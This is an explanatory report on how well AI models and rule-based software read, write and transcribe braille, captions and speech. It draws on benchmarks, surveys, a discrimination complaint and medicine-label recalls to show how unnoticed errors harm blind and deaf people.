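The Clemson test, *BrailleBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), uses 5,570 questions from five existing tests of AI models. They cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, common sense and, in two of the tests, questions that require combining facts, such as which of two people is older. The team converted every question into both grades of braille with Liblouis, the free rule-based translator, and compared each model's answers with its answers to the same questions in print. The models got no examples and no key to the braille.

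The questions were in Braille ASCII, a format for braille files that represents each cell with a keyboard character. "Who is older" becomes ",who is older" in Grade 1, where the comma is the capital sign. In Grade 2 it becomes ",:o is old}", because ":" is the sign for "wh" and "}" is the sign for "er". The number 16 is "#af". A model therefore has to interpret familiar characters by their braille meanings instead of their usual ones.

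Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six models. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly in English, and how often it returned nothing.

| Test | Print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Blank answers, Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 97.3 | 89.8 | 67.9 | 12.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 100.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 20.0 |
| Common sense | 88.6 | 86.9 | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 40.0 | 38.8 | 12.0 | 64.9 |
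| Combining facts (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 46.7 | 49.5 | 6.9 | 71.6 |

On average, Opus's accuracy fell by 3.5 points in Grade 1 braille and 34.9 points in Grade 2. Weaker models lost most of their accuracy even in Grade 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 96.2% of the arithmetic right in print but 35.6% in Grade 1, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1% to 7.3%.

Blank answers explain much of Opus's drop in Grade 2. It answered fewer than half of the common-sense questions, but about 76% of the answers it gave were right. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish why it left the rest blank, partly because the companies that host such models don't reveal when a content filter has blocked a response. Fixing the blanks might raise its scores considerably, though it may have answered the questions that were easier to read.

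Opus did slightly better on one of the factual tests in Grade 1 braille than in print, apparently because it reasoned through the braille questions more often. It did so in 97% of its responses to the Grade 1 questions and only 57% of its responses to the print ones. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step on the print questions, its score rose from 46.7% to 56.1%.

### Where reading breaks down

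Zhang and colleagues also asked five of the models to turn braille into print. In Grade 1, Opus got 97% of numbers right, while the others got between 10% and 37%. A number sign turns the letters after it into digits, and the weaker models probably stopped applying it partway through. In Grade 2, Opus read 72% of contracted words correctly, but because mistakes add up over a sentence, it got only 2% of sentences exactly right, or 28% ignoring punctuation. In Grade 1, it got 40% of sentences exactly right, or 88% ignoring punctuation.

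Including a list of braille signs in the prompt helped the models with Grade 1 arithmetic. On a sample of 100 questions, Opus improved from 89 correct answers to 97, and Haiku from 34 to 73. In Grade 2, however, the list cut Opus's score from 63 to 30. The list doesn't show which of a cell's meanings applies in a particular word, but that doesn't explain why Opus did so much worse with it.

Scores also depend on the file format. Unicode, the international standard for computer text, has a separate character for each braille cell, such as ⠋. When the researchers wrote the same cells in Unicode, Opus scored zero on all five tests in both grades. Refusals and blank answers also count as zero, so Opus may still be able to read Unicode braille. Haiku's score on Grade 1 competition mathematics rose from one question in 30 to three. When the researchers listed each cell's dot numbers instead, almost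 no model could answer.

In most of the tests, the instructions were still in English. When the instructions were in braille as well, Opus's score on the 100 arithmetic questions fell from 89 to 73 in Grade 1 and from 63 to 44 in Grade 2. On competition mathematics in Grade 2, it fell from 76.7% to zero.

People who type in braille will rarely run into these problems, because their screen reader or braille device turns the typing into print before the AI model receives it and turns the reply back into braille. This conversion has faults, such as the broken web addresses that Liblouis produces, but it is much more reliable than asking Opus 4.8 to read Grade 2 braille. The models' weaknesses matter more when someone uploads a braille file or pastes in braille text.

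### Answers in braille

Opus could also write braille. Given arithmetic questions in print, it wrote the correct answer in Grade 1 braille 91.7% of the time and in Grade 2 braille 86.0% of the time. It did worse on common-sense questions, at 55.0% and 46.5%.

These scores can overstate a model's braille ability, because a lower-case word such as "bank" looks the same in print and in Braille ASCII. A model that replies in English instead of braille can still be marked correct. Haiku scored 75.3% on the common-sense questions, whose answers are words, but only 5.0% on arithmetic, where it had to write 18, for example, as "#ah". It probably answered many of the common-sense questions in plain English.

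The scores are also doubtful because the researchers used Liblouis to turn the models' braille answers back into print. Liblouis can turn incorrect braille into the right print, as with the name "BLV", so a model can get credit for a mistake. It can also garble correct braille, such as a web address, and the model would then lose credit. According to the manual, the developers of Liblouis and most of the people who wrote its tables focused for many years mainly on translating print into braille.

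The effect on the Clemson scores is probably small, because most of the answers are short numbers or common words and experts reviewed the braille questions. It would be larger in a test of names, web addresses and unusual symbols, where a better translator would be most useful.

### Photographs of braille

A model reading braille in a photograph first has to find the dots, and embossed dots are often the same colour as the paper. *Learning to Read Braille* presents the AI4Bharat test, which has 259 photographs of signs, labels, book pages and other braille. Of these, 215 are in Grade 1 and only 44 in Grade 2. Two people transcribed each photograph and checked each other's work, so the correct answers don't depend on Liblouis.

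The main measure is exact match, the share of photographs that a system transcribes without error. The table also shows the character error rate (CER), which is calculated like the word error rate but counts characters instead of words.

| System | Exact match, Grade 1 | Exact match, Grade 2 | CER, Grade 1 | CER, Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 88.37% | 40.91% | 1.9% | 25.2% |
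| AI4Bharat's trained model | 86.98% | 61.36% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.79% | 0% | 24.4% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.95% | 11.36% | 37.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.16% | 4.55% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.79% | 0% | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.93% | 0% | 93.4% | 75.5% |

Opus 4.8 answered nearly 90% of the Clemson arithmetic questions in Grade 1 text, but it transcribed only two of the 215 Grade 1 photographs correctly. Its main difficulty with photographs is therefore probably recognizing the dots rather than understanding the code.

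Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are programs that let a model use other software. In this test, Claude Code cropped and enlarged the photographs and adjusted their contrast until the model could make out the dots, but the model still had to read the braille itself. Each photograph took about three minutes and cost $0.58, which may be acceptable for a letter but not for a book.

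General-purpose models are quickly getting better at reading braille. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly transcribed nearly five times as many photographs of Grade 1 braille as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 are the newest models tested in either BrailleBench benchmark, so later models may well do better.

### Training on artificial pictures

AI4Bharat's own model has 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which makes it small enough to be inexpensive to run. It processes each photograph in a single pass. The team trained it on about 277,000 artificial pictures of braille and no real photographs. They used Liblouis to convert web text into braille, then varied the lighting, paper, spacing and camera angle. They scrambled the letters in a quarter of the texts so that the model had to read every cell instead of predicting the word.

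The researchers trained the same small model on an artificial collection of pictures from an earlier project. It got 96% of new pictures from that collection exactly right, but only 3.26% of the real Grade 1 photographs. A high score on artificial pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model can read a braille sign on a door.

Training on more data, 500,000 pictures of longer texts, lowered exact match on all 259 photographs from 82.63% to 72.97%, perhaps because most of the photographs show only a few words. Extra training on 15,000 pictures of short texts reversed most of the loss.

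The trained model read 27 of the 44 Grade 2 photographs correctly and Claude Code read 18, but with so few photographs, chance could easily shift either score by ten percentage points. Nine of Claude Code's 26 failures were also only errors in word spacing, as in "whenOscar".

### Why longer texts lower the score

Suppose a system has an independent 0.5% chance of getting each character wrong. The probability that it transcribes n characters perfectly is

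0.995ⁿ

which is about 94% for 12 characters and 70% for 72. Those are the average lengths of the Grade 1 and Grade 2 texts in the AI4Bharat test. A system that read both grades equally well could therefore score 24 points lower on Grade 2.

CER helps separate the effect of text length from that of contractions. The trained model's CER rose only from 2.5% in Grade 1 to 3.5% in Grade 2, so the longer texts probably account for most of its drop in exact match. Claude Code's CER rose from 1.9% to 25.2%, so Grade 2 was harder for it, even allowing for length. Of the 20 Grade 2 texts with at least seven words, the trained model got ten exactly right, Claude Code two and GPT-6.1 Sol none.

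Real errors also cluster. If the errors behind the trained model's 3.5% error rate had fallen at random, only about 8% of 72-character texts would have been perfect, but the model got 61% of the photographed Grade 2 texts exactly right. A teacher marking homework might find no mistakes on most pages and several on some of the others.

### Fluent guesses

GPT-5.6 Sol transcribed eight unrelated photographs as "hello world", and Opus 4.8 transcribed 14 as "can". A user who tried a few photographs would soon stop trusting such a model.

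Errors from more accurate systems can be harder to notice. Claude Code read "mother's" as "men's", and for one page it produced a sentence from a different page of the same book. The trained model once replaced "like to" with "cannot". The people most likely to photograph braille are sighted parents and teachers who can't read it, so they can't tell a transcription with errors like these from a correct one.

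GPT-6.1 Sol more often left text out. It returned nothing for 30 of the Grade 1 photographs and 22 of the Grade 2 ones. Users can easily notice a blank, but they may not realize that an answer is incomplete. For example, the model returned only "we" for "Lucy saw it when Oscar opened his book".

### Mathematics

In *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics*, Groß, Soiffer and Soiffer tested how well leading commercial and open models translate between two braille codes for mathematics and MathML, the markup that web pages use for formulas. For Nemeth Code, the best set-up used thousands of examples and reached 92% accuracy in both directions, while results for Unified English Braille (UEB) were lower both ways. The researchers attach some caveats to the numbers but consider translation of technical braille to be "nearing viability".

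If 92% is the share of formulas that came out right, a worksheet with 25 formulas would have two wrong ones on average. Readers can often use context to correct a misspelled word, but it is little help in finding a wrong formula, because x² + 3 and x² + 8 are equally plausible. At this accuracy, the models could save a transcriber time on a first draft, but someone would need to check every formula in an exam paper.

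AI could be most useful for the many mathematical braille codes that have little or no software support. However, Nemeth Code and UEB are among the most widely used, so models have probably seen more of them than of other codes. The weaker results for UEB suggest that a model that handles one code well won't necessarily handle another.

The Clemson team wrote the formulas in its questions on a single line and translated them into UEB, so the questions can't show how well models handle Nemeth Code.

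### Chinese braille

English braille records the spelling of a word, so the letters are nearly always recoverable. Chinese braille records the sound of each character, with up to three cells for the consonant, vowel and tone, and many characters share a sound. *Vision-Braille* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "yi", which can stand for more than a hundred common characters. The paper also cites a study of a large collection of Chinese braille in which writers left out up to 90% of the tones. Readers and software both have to work out the meaning from context, much as a speech recogniser chooses between "flour" and "flower".

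*BrailleLLM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing Chinese language model with 7 billion parameters for braille. A language model stores the meaning of each piece of text as a list of numbers. The researchers gave each braille syllable the average of the lists for text with the same pronunciation. New braille symbols would normally start with numbers unrelated to Chinese, and the model would have to learn the connection from scarce examples.

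After training on 10,000 sentences, BrailleLLM had a character error rate (CER) of 5.4%, compared with 8.7% for the same model with ordinary training. With only 3,000 sentences, the gap was wider, at 11.8% against 26.6%. In a sentence about how Louis Braille lost his sight as a child, the model with ordinary training replaced "lost his sight" (shīmíng) with the similar-sounding word for "statement" (shēngmíng) and turned the Chinese for "in childhood" into the English word "Nine", while BrailleLLM got both right.

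### What a BLEU score measures

Research on Chinese braille mostly reports BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that comes from machine translation. It measures how many short runs of words in the output also appear in the correct text:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four-word runs. B lowers the score if the output is shorter than the correct text and is otherwise 1. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

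Suppose the correct text is "Take two tablets daily after food". If the output has "ten" instead of "two", it matches five of the six words, three of the five word pairs, two of the four three-word sequences and one of the three four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU score of 53.7. Replacing "after" with "with" is nearly harmless but gives the same score. Character error rate (CER) is even less helpful here. It is 6% for the wrong number of tablets and 12% for "with", because changing "two" to "ten" takes two character edits and changing "after" to "with" takes four.

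A BLEU score of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words are right, and neither BLEU nor CER measures how serious the errors are.

### From sentences to pages

BrailleLLM had a BLEU score of 91.15 on single sentences that included the tones. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Wu and colleagues tested it on longer passages with 90% of the tones removed, and its score fell to 5.36. This was a difficult test because BrailleLLM's training had included neither passages nor missing tones, but real braille, such as a student's homework, may well contain both.

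Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on single sentences, then on passages, and finally on passages with fewer and fewer tones. It scored 83.28 on the passages, with a character error rate of 9.9%, or roughly 30 wrong characters in a passage of 300. A 235-billion-parameter model without such training scored only 0.03, even though the researchers gave it the braille rules and a worked example.

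Software had generated nearly all of this braille. For a more realistic test, an expert from the Chinese Braille Library transcribed three short passages by hand, and the system scored 76.66 on them. The score rose to 83.95 after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected likely mistakes. Three passages are too few to establish how well the system would work in a school.

The correction step is meant to let teachers mark homework even if they can't read braille. However, because Gemini looks for misplaced punctuation and for words that sound right but don't fit, it may correct the student's own mistakes along with the software's. A teacher could then give full marks for an answer that the student didn't write.

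These scores also apply only when the system starts with the correct dots. Wu and colleagues' system for reading braille from images misread about 1% of cells on single-sided paper but about 15% when dots from the other side of the sheet interfered. Braille books commonly use both sides to save paper.

### Korean braille

Converting Korean print into braille is mostly regular, but the rules have many exceptions. Older programs make mistakes with sentences that mix Korean and English, with units of measurement and with the spacing around brackets. Digital Today's *KAIST develops K-Braille braille translation engine, confirms 100 percent accuracy* describes K-Braille, a program that the Korean university KAIST announced in March 2026. The program analyses the grammar of a sentence before converting it, which sounds closer to a more sophisticated set of rules than to a neural network that writes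 braille directly.

KAIST researchers tested K-Braille, their Korean-to-braille transcription program, on 17,943 sentences from the country's largest collection of matched print and braille. Its output followed the braille rules 100% of the time and was on average 99.81% similar in structure to the reference braille. It scored higher on both measures than Jumsarang, the official program. Lee calls the 100% score "True Adjusted Accuracy" in *KAIST researchers develop next-generation Korean-Braille transcription program*. Since the similarity was slightly below 100%, the team must have accepted some output that differed from the reference as correct, so the perfect score depends partly on what they counted as an error. K-Braille does not yet cover mathematics, science symbols or music.

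Translating Korean braille into print is harder than the reverse because some cells can be either a consonant or a digit. *I'm Sorry, but I Can't Help with Braille* (Abdullah, 2026) tested leading language models in both directions and found their output consistently poor and unstable. A small model trained for the task did much better.

### Rules or trained models?

Rule-based software is the better choice for translating ordinary English text into braille and back. The Braille Authority of North America committee found very few contraction errors in the best rule-based software, while Opus 4.8 misread most Grade 2 sentences. Rule-based software also works instantly on a cheap device, and its mistakes are easier to fix. An AI model can still answer a braille reader's questions well if it works in print and translation software handles the braille.

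Reading braille in photographs requires a trained model, because a table of rules can't find dots obscured by shadow. Of the systems in the AI4Bharat test, the small trained model is the most practical for English. It came close to Claude Code in Grade 1 and did better in Grade 2, while avoiding Claude Code's delay and cost. Developers could also combine the two approaches by using a neural network to identify the cells and rules to translate them. Mistakes would then be easier to trace, although one misread dot could still turn "can" into "do".

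For mathematics, rule-based translation software is safer than AI wherever it supports the braille code needed. Where it doesn't, an AI draft that a transcriber corrects may be better than no braille at all.

The case for trained models is strongest in Chinese, but only for turning braille into print, where the software has to choose between characters that sound the same. Turning print into Chinese braille is more predictable, and both Chinese teams used rule-based tools to do it when creating their training data. Huang and colleagues had ten braille and AI specialists correct the tools' output, which contained wrong word divisions, tones and punctuation.

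## What happens when an error goes unnoticed?

Because of unnoticed errors, medicine boxes have shown the wrong strength in braille and disabled students in England have received faulty exam questions. Caption users also report serious mistakes, such as a wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. Proven injuries are hard to find, partly because people can't report an error they never noticed.

### How errors stay hidden

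Suppose a receptionist says the clinic closes at five and the captions show nine. A deaf patient has no reason to doubt the captions. The receptionist could spot the mistake, but hearing people rarely read captions of their own speech.

Braille errors can persist for the same reason. In *Psst, Pass It On*, Chamberlain (2003) points out that most hotel and restaurant managers don't know braille and trust the manufacturer to translate their signs correctly. She asks blind and sighted braille readers to report the mistakes they find.

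Having the original doesn't help a person catch errors if they can't use it. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes software that answers blind readers' questions about technical documents and keeps the source PDF so that answers can be checked against it. Its developers acknowledge that this may not be practical for a blind reader. People can also compare an answer with what they already know or ask someone else, but both take effort.

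Blind people catch some errors without help. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), participants used software that identified foods, such as crisps, soft drinks and cans, from a camera image. On average, they noticed 49% of its mistakes. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) suggests that they missed so many because the packages had similar shapes and sizes. The 49% figure doesn't apply directly to captions, because caption readers can use the rest of the conversation as a clue but have no object to feel.

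### The American Foundation for the Blind survey

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed 1,735 American adults who used AI between July and October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), published in March, reports the general results. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, covers captions, image descriptions and speaking devices in more detail.

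One question for caption users was whether an error in AI captions had ever harmed them or caused them difficulty.

| Group | Caption users | Reported a harmful mistake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf or hard of hearing (DHH) | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| No disability | 315 | 14 | 4% |

Hanuschock and Silverman give 15% for the middle group, but 57 out of 473 is 12%. Their figure would be right if only about 380 people in that group had answered the question, but they don't mention any missing answers.

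DHH participants may have reported more harm partly because they used captions more. Among DHH participants, 54% used AI captions every day, compared with 20% of hearing participants. Hanuschock and Silverman add that DHH people may rely on captions in more important situations and are less able to check them by listening.

The 24% figure represents 13 of 54 people, so even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 37%. The sample wasn't random, because the American Foundation for the Blind's *New AFB Survey Seeks Better Understanding of AI Usage* invited any adult living in the United States to take part. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. About 72% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the survey left out people who had given up on AI. Participants also decided for themselves what counted as harm,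 and nobody checked their accounts.

### Why surveys miss unnoticed errors

A survey can count a harmful error only if the person affected discovered it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people each suffer one harmful caption error, and half of them discover it. The survey will count 20 of the 40. If each of the 40 had instead suffered three such errors, with an even chance of discovering each one, about 35 would know of at least one. The undercount is therefore worst among people who have rarely been harmed.

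Some people notice the harm but not the error that caused it. Someone who arrives for an appointment on the wrong day may assume that they misread the date or that the receptionist gave them the wrong one.

AFB's accuracy ratings may also reflect unnoticed errors. Half of disabled caption users rated the captions "mostly accurate", compared with 59% of nondisabled users. For AI descriptions of images, 59% of disabled users and 52% of nondisabled users chose that rating. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people find caption errors easier to detect than description errors. But the description ratings could also differ because the groups used the tools for different tasks. Among blind and low-vision users, 93% used them to read text, compared with 60% of sighted users, and the tools may be better at reading text than at describing scenes.

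Unnoticed errors make the survey's figures too low, while self-selection may make them too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What caption users reported

One participant's captions gave the wrong date for their US citizenship ceremony. Another participant wrote, "One skipped word almost killed my dog. Literally." A third was distressed by captions that falsely showed a colleague using a racial slur.

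These first-hand accounts of real mistakes are very short. Hanuschock and Silverman don't report whether the first person missed the ceremony or which word was missing in the third case. All three people eventually found out about the errors. If the second person had believed the captions, the colleague could have lost a friend or faced a complaint without knowing why.

Other participants said captions had made some conversations difficult. One used them for video calls with a grandmother who was nearly deaf. The captions worked poorly when the grandmother's roommate had the television on or a nurse came in, and they often got the grandmother's own words wrong. The participant wondered whether the grandmother's age or strong southern accent was the cause.

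### Misread medicine labels and tax forms

One participant asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medicine, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The error occurred in reading the photograph, so even perfect text-to-speech (TTS) or braille translation would have passed on the wrong instruction.

The participant noticed the error because a tube of ointment doesn't contain tablets. If the tool had changed "twice a day" to "four times a day", the answer would have sounded reasonable. Another participant used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking the information with a person.

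Of 290 blind and low-vision users of these tools, 61 (21%) reported a harmful mistake, compared with about 9% of sighted users. Blind people also used the tools more often, with just over half using them daily, compared with 9% of sighted users.

### Speaking devices

The survey also included 27 people who communicate through a device or app, most of them with a synthetic voice. They rated three aspects of their main voice:

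| Question | Best ratings | Middle ratings | Worst ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the voice? | 30% very good | 44% OK | 26% bad or very bad |
| Do other people understand it? | 30% always | 52% mostly, 11% OK | 7% sometimes or always misunderstand |
| Does it represent you? | 52% somewhat or very well | 26% OK | 22% not at all |

The sample is so small that the 7% is only two users. The middle question is also hard for users to answer, because they learn of a misunderstanding only if the listener asks or responds oddly, and a listener who mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" may just nod.

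Automatic captions can add another error when someone uses a speaking device on a video call. One survey participant called AI captions "horrible" at transcribing some of these devices. This is one person's opinion, but there is little other evidence on the subject.

### A deaf worker's low score

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) describes how speech recognition errors can count against the speaker. The ACLU filed it against the American software company Intuit on behalf of D.K., a deaf tax adviser. The complaint says Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. It says the software misrecognised some of D.K.'s words because of her deaf accent and reported that she was departing from the script.

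A low score surprised an Intuit worker because customers rated her highly. She learned the reason after a meeting with her manager. Her supervisors told her they couldn't make the measurement more accurate, and the company moved her from phone calls to text chat. She still received a bonus every year.

In 2024, D.K. applied for a promotion at Intuit and had to record answers to a video interview on HireVue's platform. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit told her the platform had its own subtitles, she recalls in an account published by the ACLU of Florida, but some of the audio had none, so she had to rely on Google Chrome's automatic captions. She didn't get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to "practice active listening".

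These are allegations. D.K. and her manager traced the low script score to misrecognised words, but for the interview, ACLU argues only that HireVue's system was likely to misrecognise her. It cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which speech recognisers got, on average, half the words wrong for DHH speakers. That makes an unfair score plausible, but it doesn't prove that D.K. was denied the promotion because of a wrong transcript.

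### Health care, courts and emergencies

There is little documented harm from some of the most serious risks, such as invented text in hospital transcripts. In court, a missing "not" could plausibly reverse a deaf witness's understanding of a question, or the court's understanding of the answer, though this example is not a documented case.

Some participants in the AFB survey reported that their voice assistants misheard them and called emergency services. One blind participant's screen reader and voice assistant began working differently after an update. The participant called this "extremely stressful" and said it involved an emergency, but the published account doesn't include details of what happened.

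### Wrong braille on medicines

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has issued several warnings about wrong braille on medicine boxes. Four of them involved the strength:

| Medicine | Correct strength | Strength in braille | Warning | Risk or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prednisolone, a steroid | 5 mg | 1 mg | April 2019 | Risk to patients who rely solely on braille |
| Hay fever nasal sprays | 50 micrograms | "EJ" micrograms | March 2022 | No dosing risk |
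| Keppra, for epilepsy | 500 mg | 1000 mg | May 2024 | Recall from pharmacies and wholesalers |
| Hiprex | 1 g | 1 mg | April 2026 | No dosing risk |

The Keppra error lasted longest. MHRA's *Class 3 Medicines Defect Information* (2024) lists 28 affected batches, which went out between August 2023 and April 2024. About 70% of the packs had the wrong braille. If a doctor had prescribed 1000 mg, a patient who relied on the braille might have taken one tablet instead of two, and too little epilepsy medicine can lead to seizures.

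The notice doesn't report any injuries, but the recall covered only pharmacies and wholesalers, so patients kept the packs they already had at home. The MHRA reminded patients to follow the dispensing label, but a blind person may be unable to read that label either.

The UK medicines regulator told pharmacists not to give the affected prednisolone packs to people who rely solely on braille, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA issues drug alert for prednisolone tablets after dosage mislabelling in Braille* (2019). Someone who needed 5 mg and believed the tablets were 1 mg might have taken five times the right dose by taking five of them.

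The nasal spray error came from one extra space. The Braille Authority of North America's *Guidelines for the Creation of Braille Signage* (2024) explain that a space ends the effect of the number sign. The extra space therefore changed "50" to "EJ". Community Pharmacy England's *MHRA Class 4 Medicines Defect Information* (2022) lists this fault on two brands. A braille reader would probably have noticed it, since "EJ micrograms" makes no sense.

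Hiprex comes in only one strength, so the MHRA saw no danger of patients taking the wrong dose. But its *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2026) shows the first faulty packs went out nearly six months before the warning. The print on the box was correct, so a sighted pharmacist had no reason to suspect a problem.

The notices are evidence of how long braille errors can go unnoticed. They don't show whether a person or a translation program made the errors, so they aren't evidence of how often software causes them.

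### Exam papers

In summer 2025, exam boards in England reported nine errors that appeared only in the braille versions of school exams, including raised diagrams. They had reported 20 the year before, according to Ofqual (2025), the exams regulator. The boards produced 3,655 modified papers in 2025, but that total includes large print and other formats, so the error rate for braille is unknown.

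In a letter to a member of parliament, Ofqual (2025) described how exam boards handled 26 errors that appeared only in modified papers or materials in 2024. The boards found 12 before the exam and sent replacements. They found the other 14 during or after the exam, and either left out the question or made allowances for the students.

Here, disabled students received faulty materials that other students didn't. Leaving out a question can make the marks fairer, but a student who spent ten minutes on it has still lost that time. As with the medicines, the regulator doesn't separate software errors from human ones. Its figures also exclude unreported errors.

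### Fatigue, withdrawal and blame

Captions can be tiring even without mistakes, because people often speak faster than others can read. Kuhn and colleagues also found that participants had mostly bad experiences with automatic captions and preferred professional ones. Errors probably add to the fatigue, because readers have to work out an odd phrase while new text keeps arriving.

Getting captions can also take work. Among DHH participants in the AFB survey, 47% of those who used captions daily had to request them or set them up at least half the time, compared with 22% of those who used captions less often. The researchers advise caution because they didn't ask how much of a burden this was.

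People may stop using a tool after a bad error. The participant with the skin medicine decided to check with a person instead of using AI for such tasks. That is safer, but it means depending on someone else and perhaps sharing private information. A deaf employee might also stop speaking up in meetings after several misunderstandings. The AFB survey had no question about this, so it can't show how common it is.

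Listeners and readers may also blame the person instead of the software. *Lost in Transcription*, a study cited by Thompson and colleagues, found that subtitle errors lowered people's opinions of both the speaker and the content. A deaf person whose speech produces garbled captions could seem less competent to people reading them. If software turns a blind person's correct braille into a broken web address, the recipient may think the writer can't type.

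One participant's voice assistant misheard a dictated message and sent profanity to a professional colleague. Other participants continually repeated themselves or put on a different accent to be understood. Blind and low-vision users of voice assistants can't check the text at a glance, and they were more likely than sighted users to dictate messages (82% against 54%).

### Children who learn from faulty braille

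If translation software uses a wrong braille contraction in a school worksheet, a blind child could learn it as the correct form. Sighted children see common words spelled correctly in books, on signs and on screens, but a blind child may read a word in braille only on worksheets from school. Parents who don't read braille won't notice the error.

Software can also hide a child's own mistakes, as Liblouis does with a mistyped "1st", so a sighted teacher would mark them as correct.

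There is no direct evidence of lasting harm, since Herzberg's Texas study recorded teachers' worries but didn't test children. A good braille teacher could correct a bad habit early, so the risk is probably greatest for children who rarely see such a teacher.

### Compared with no access

Imperfect captions are usually better than none. A deaf viewer who misses one captioned sentence in a film still follows far more of it than they would without captions. In the AFB survey, 64% of caption users thought human captions were better than AI ones, and 14% thought human captions were worse. This is a reason to improve captions, but it doesn't show that people would rather have none.

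A blind student at the University of Stirling in Scotland wrote in Brig News' *Stirling University could do with some dots* (2025) that she almost never gets to use the braille she learned as a child, because the campus has so few braille signs. A few misspelled signs would be more useful to her than none, as long as the room numbers were right.

AI can also give people privacy. In the survey, 60% of people who used AI image descriptions would rather have AI than a person read them sensitive information, provided the tool didn't save or share the images. If the tool shared the images with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred AI.

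But wrong information about a dose, a date or an allergy can be worse than none. An eye ointment went on sale in Britain in March 2025 with no braille on the box, according to another MHRA *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2026). A blind patient who finds no braille knows to ask what the box contains, but one who reads "1000 mg" on a box of 500 mg tablets has no reason to ask.

The alternative to automatic help is also often human help, rather than no help. D.K. asked Intuit for a human captioner but had to use automatic captions. If an employer or university decides that automatic captions are good enough to replace human captioners, a deaf person may end up with less reliable access than before.

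## Can errors be caught before they mislead someone?

Current methods catch some errors, but all of them miss many and some create new ones. Software that marks doubtful words misses about half of the mistakes, and volunteers who correct live captions remove about a third. Language models fix some errors but replace others with believable but wrong text, which is harder for a reader to notice.

### Marking doubtful words

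Most speech recognisers can give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest score is the probability that the network assigned to the word it chose. If "flour" had a probability of 0.51 and "flower" 0.49, the captions could underline "flour" as doubtful. The software marks words that score below a chosen threshold. A low threshold misses most errors, while a high one marks many correct words.

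Other scores take every possible word into account. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, describe one based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

confidence = 1 + (Σ p ln p) / ln V

V is the number of options the recogniser can choose from, and p is the probability of each. The score is 1 if one option has all the probability, and 0 if every option is equally likely. It can be misleadingly high. If a recogniser with 1,000 options is split evenly between "fifteen" and "fifty", the score is still 0.90, because the other 998 options have no probability.

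Researchers have tested how well the confidence scores from commercial and free recognisers separate right words from wrong ones. When Kuhn and Zimmermann tested OpenWER, they calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness for nine recognisers, with 1 being a perfect correlation. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) calculated the same correlation for 90 English recordings, mostly lectures.

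| Recogniser | OpenWER test, 1,000 recordings | Mostly lectures, 90 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.517 | 0.505 |
| Deepgram | 0.485 | 0.539 |
| Rev AI | 0.459 | 0.490 |
| Speechmatics | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| AssemblyAI | 0.362 | 0.274 |
| Google | 0.278 | 0.314 |
| Microsoft | 0.179 | not tested |
| Amazon | 0.148 | 0.413 |
| IBM | 0.107 | 0.515 |

Even at Whisper's 0.517, confidence accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in whether a word is right. IBM's scores were among the most informative on the lectures but nearly useless on the other recordings. Error marking tuned on one kind of speech could therefore fail on another.

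In the lecture test, between 41% and 55% of the words below the threshold were wrong, depending on the recogniser, and the software found between 36% and 64% of the errors. In a 1,000-word transcript with 80 wrong words, at Whisper's average rates, the software would mark about 90 words, 43 of them wrong, and miss the other 37 errors. At the speed of a typical lecture, the reader would see 13 marks a minute. Software in everyday use would probably do worse, because the researchers used the correct transcripts to pick the best threshold for each recording.

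Confidence scores also can't reveal a missing word, because a missing word has no score. If the recogniser drops the "not" from "do not take the tablets", every remaining word may have a high score.

### Do the marks help?

Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 hearing people to correct German transcripts while the recording played, without replaying it. In two of the three versions, a wavy red line marked doubtful words. Participants reduced the word error rate (WER) by 47% with no marks, 48% with a moderate number and 45% with many. Moderate marking drew attention to the marked words but didn't lead to better transcripts overall. About as many people preferred no marks as preferred the moderate version. Some participants had expected the feature to help, then found it irritating or began to ignore it.

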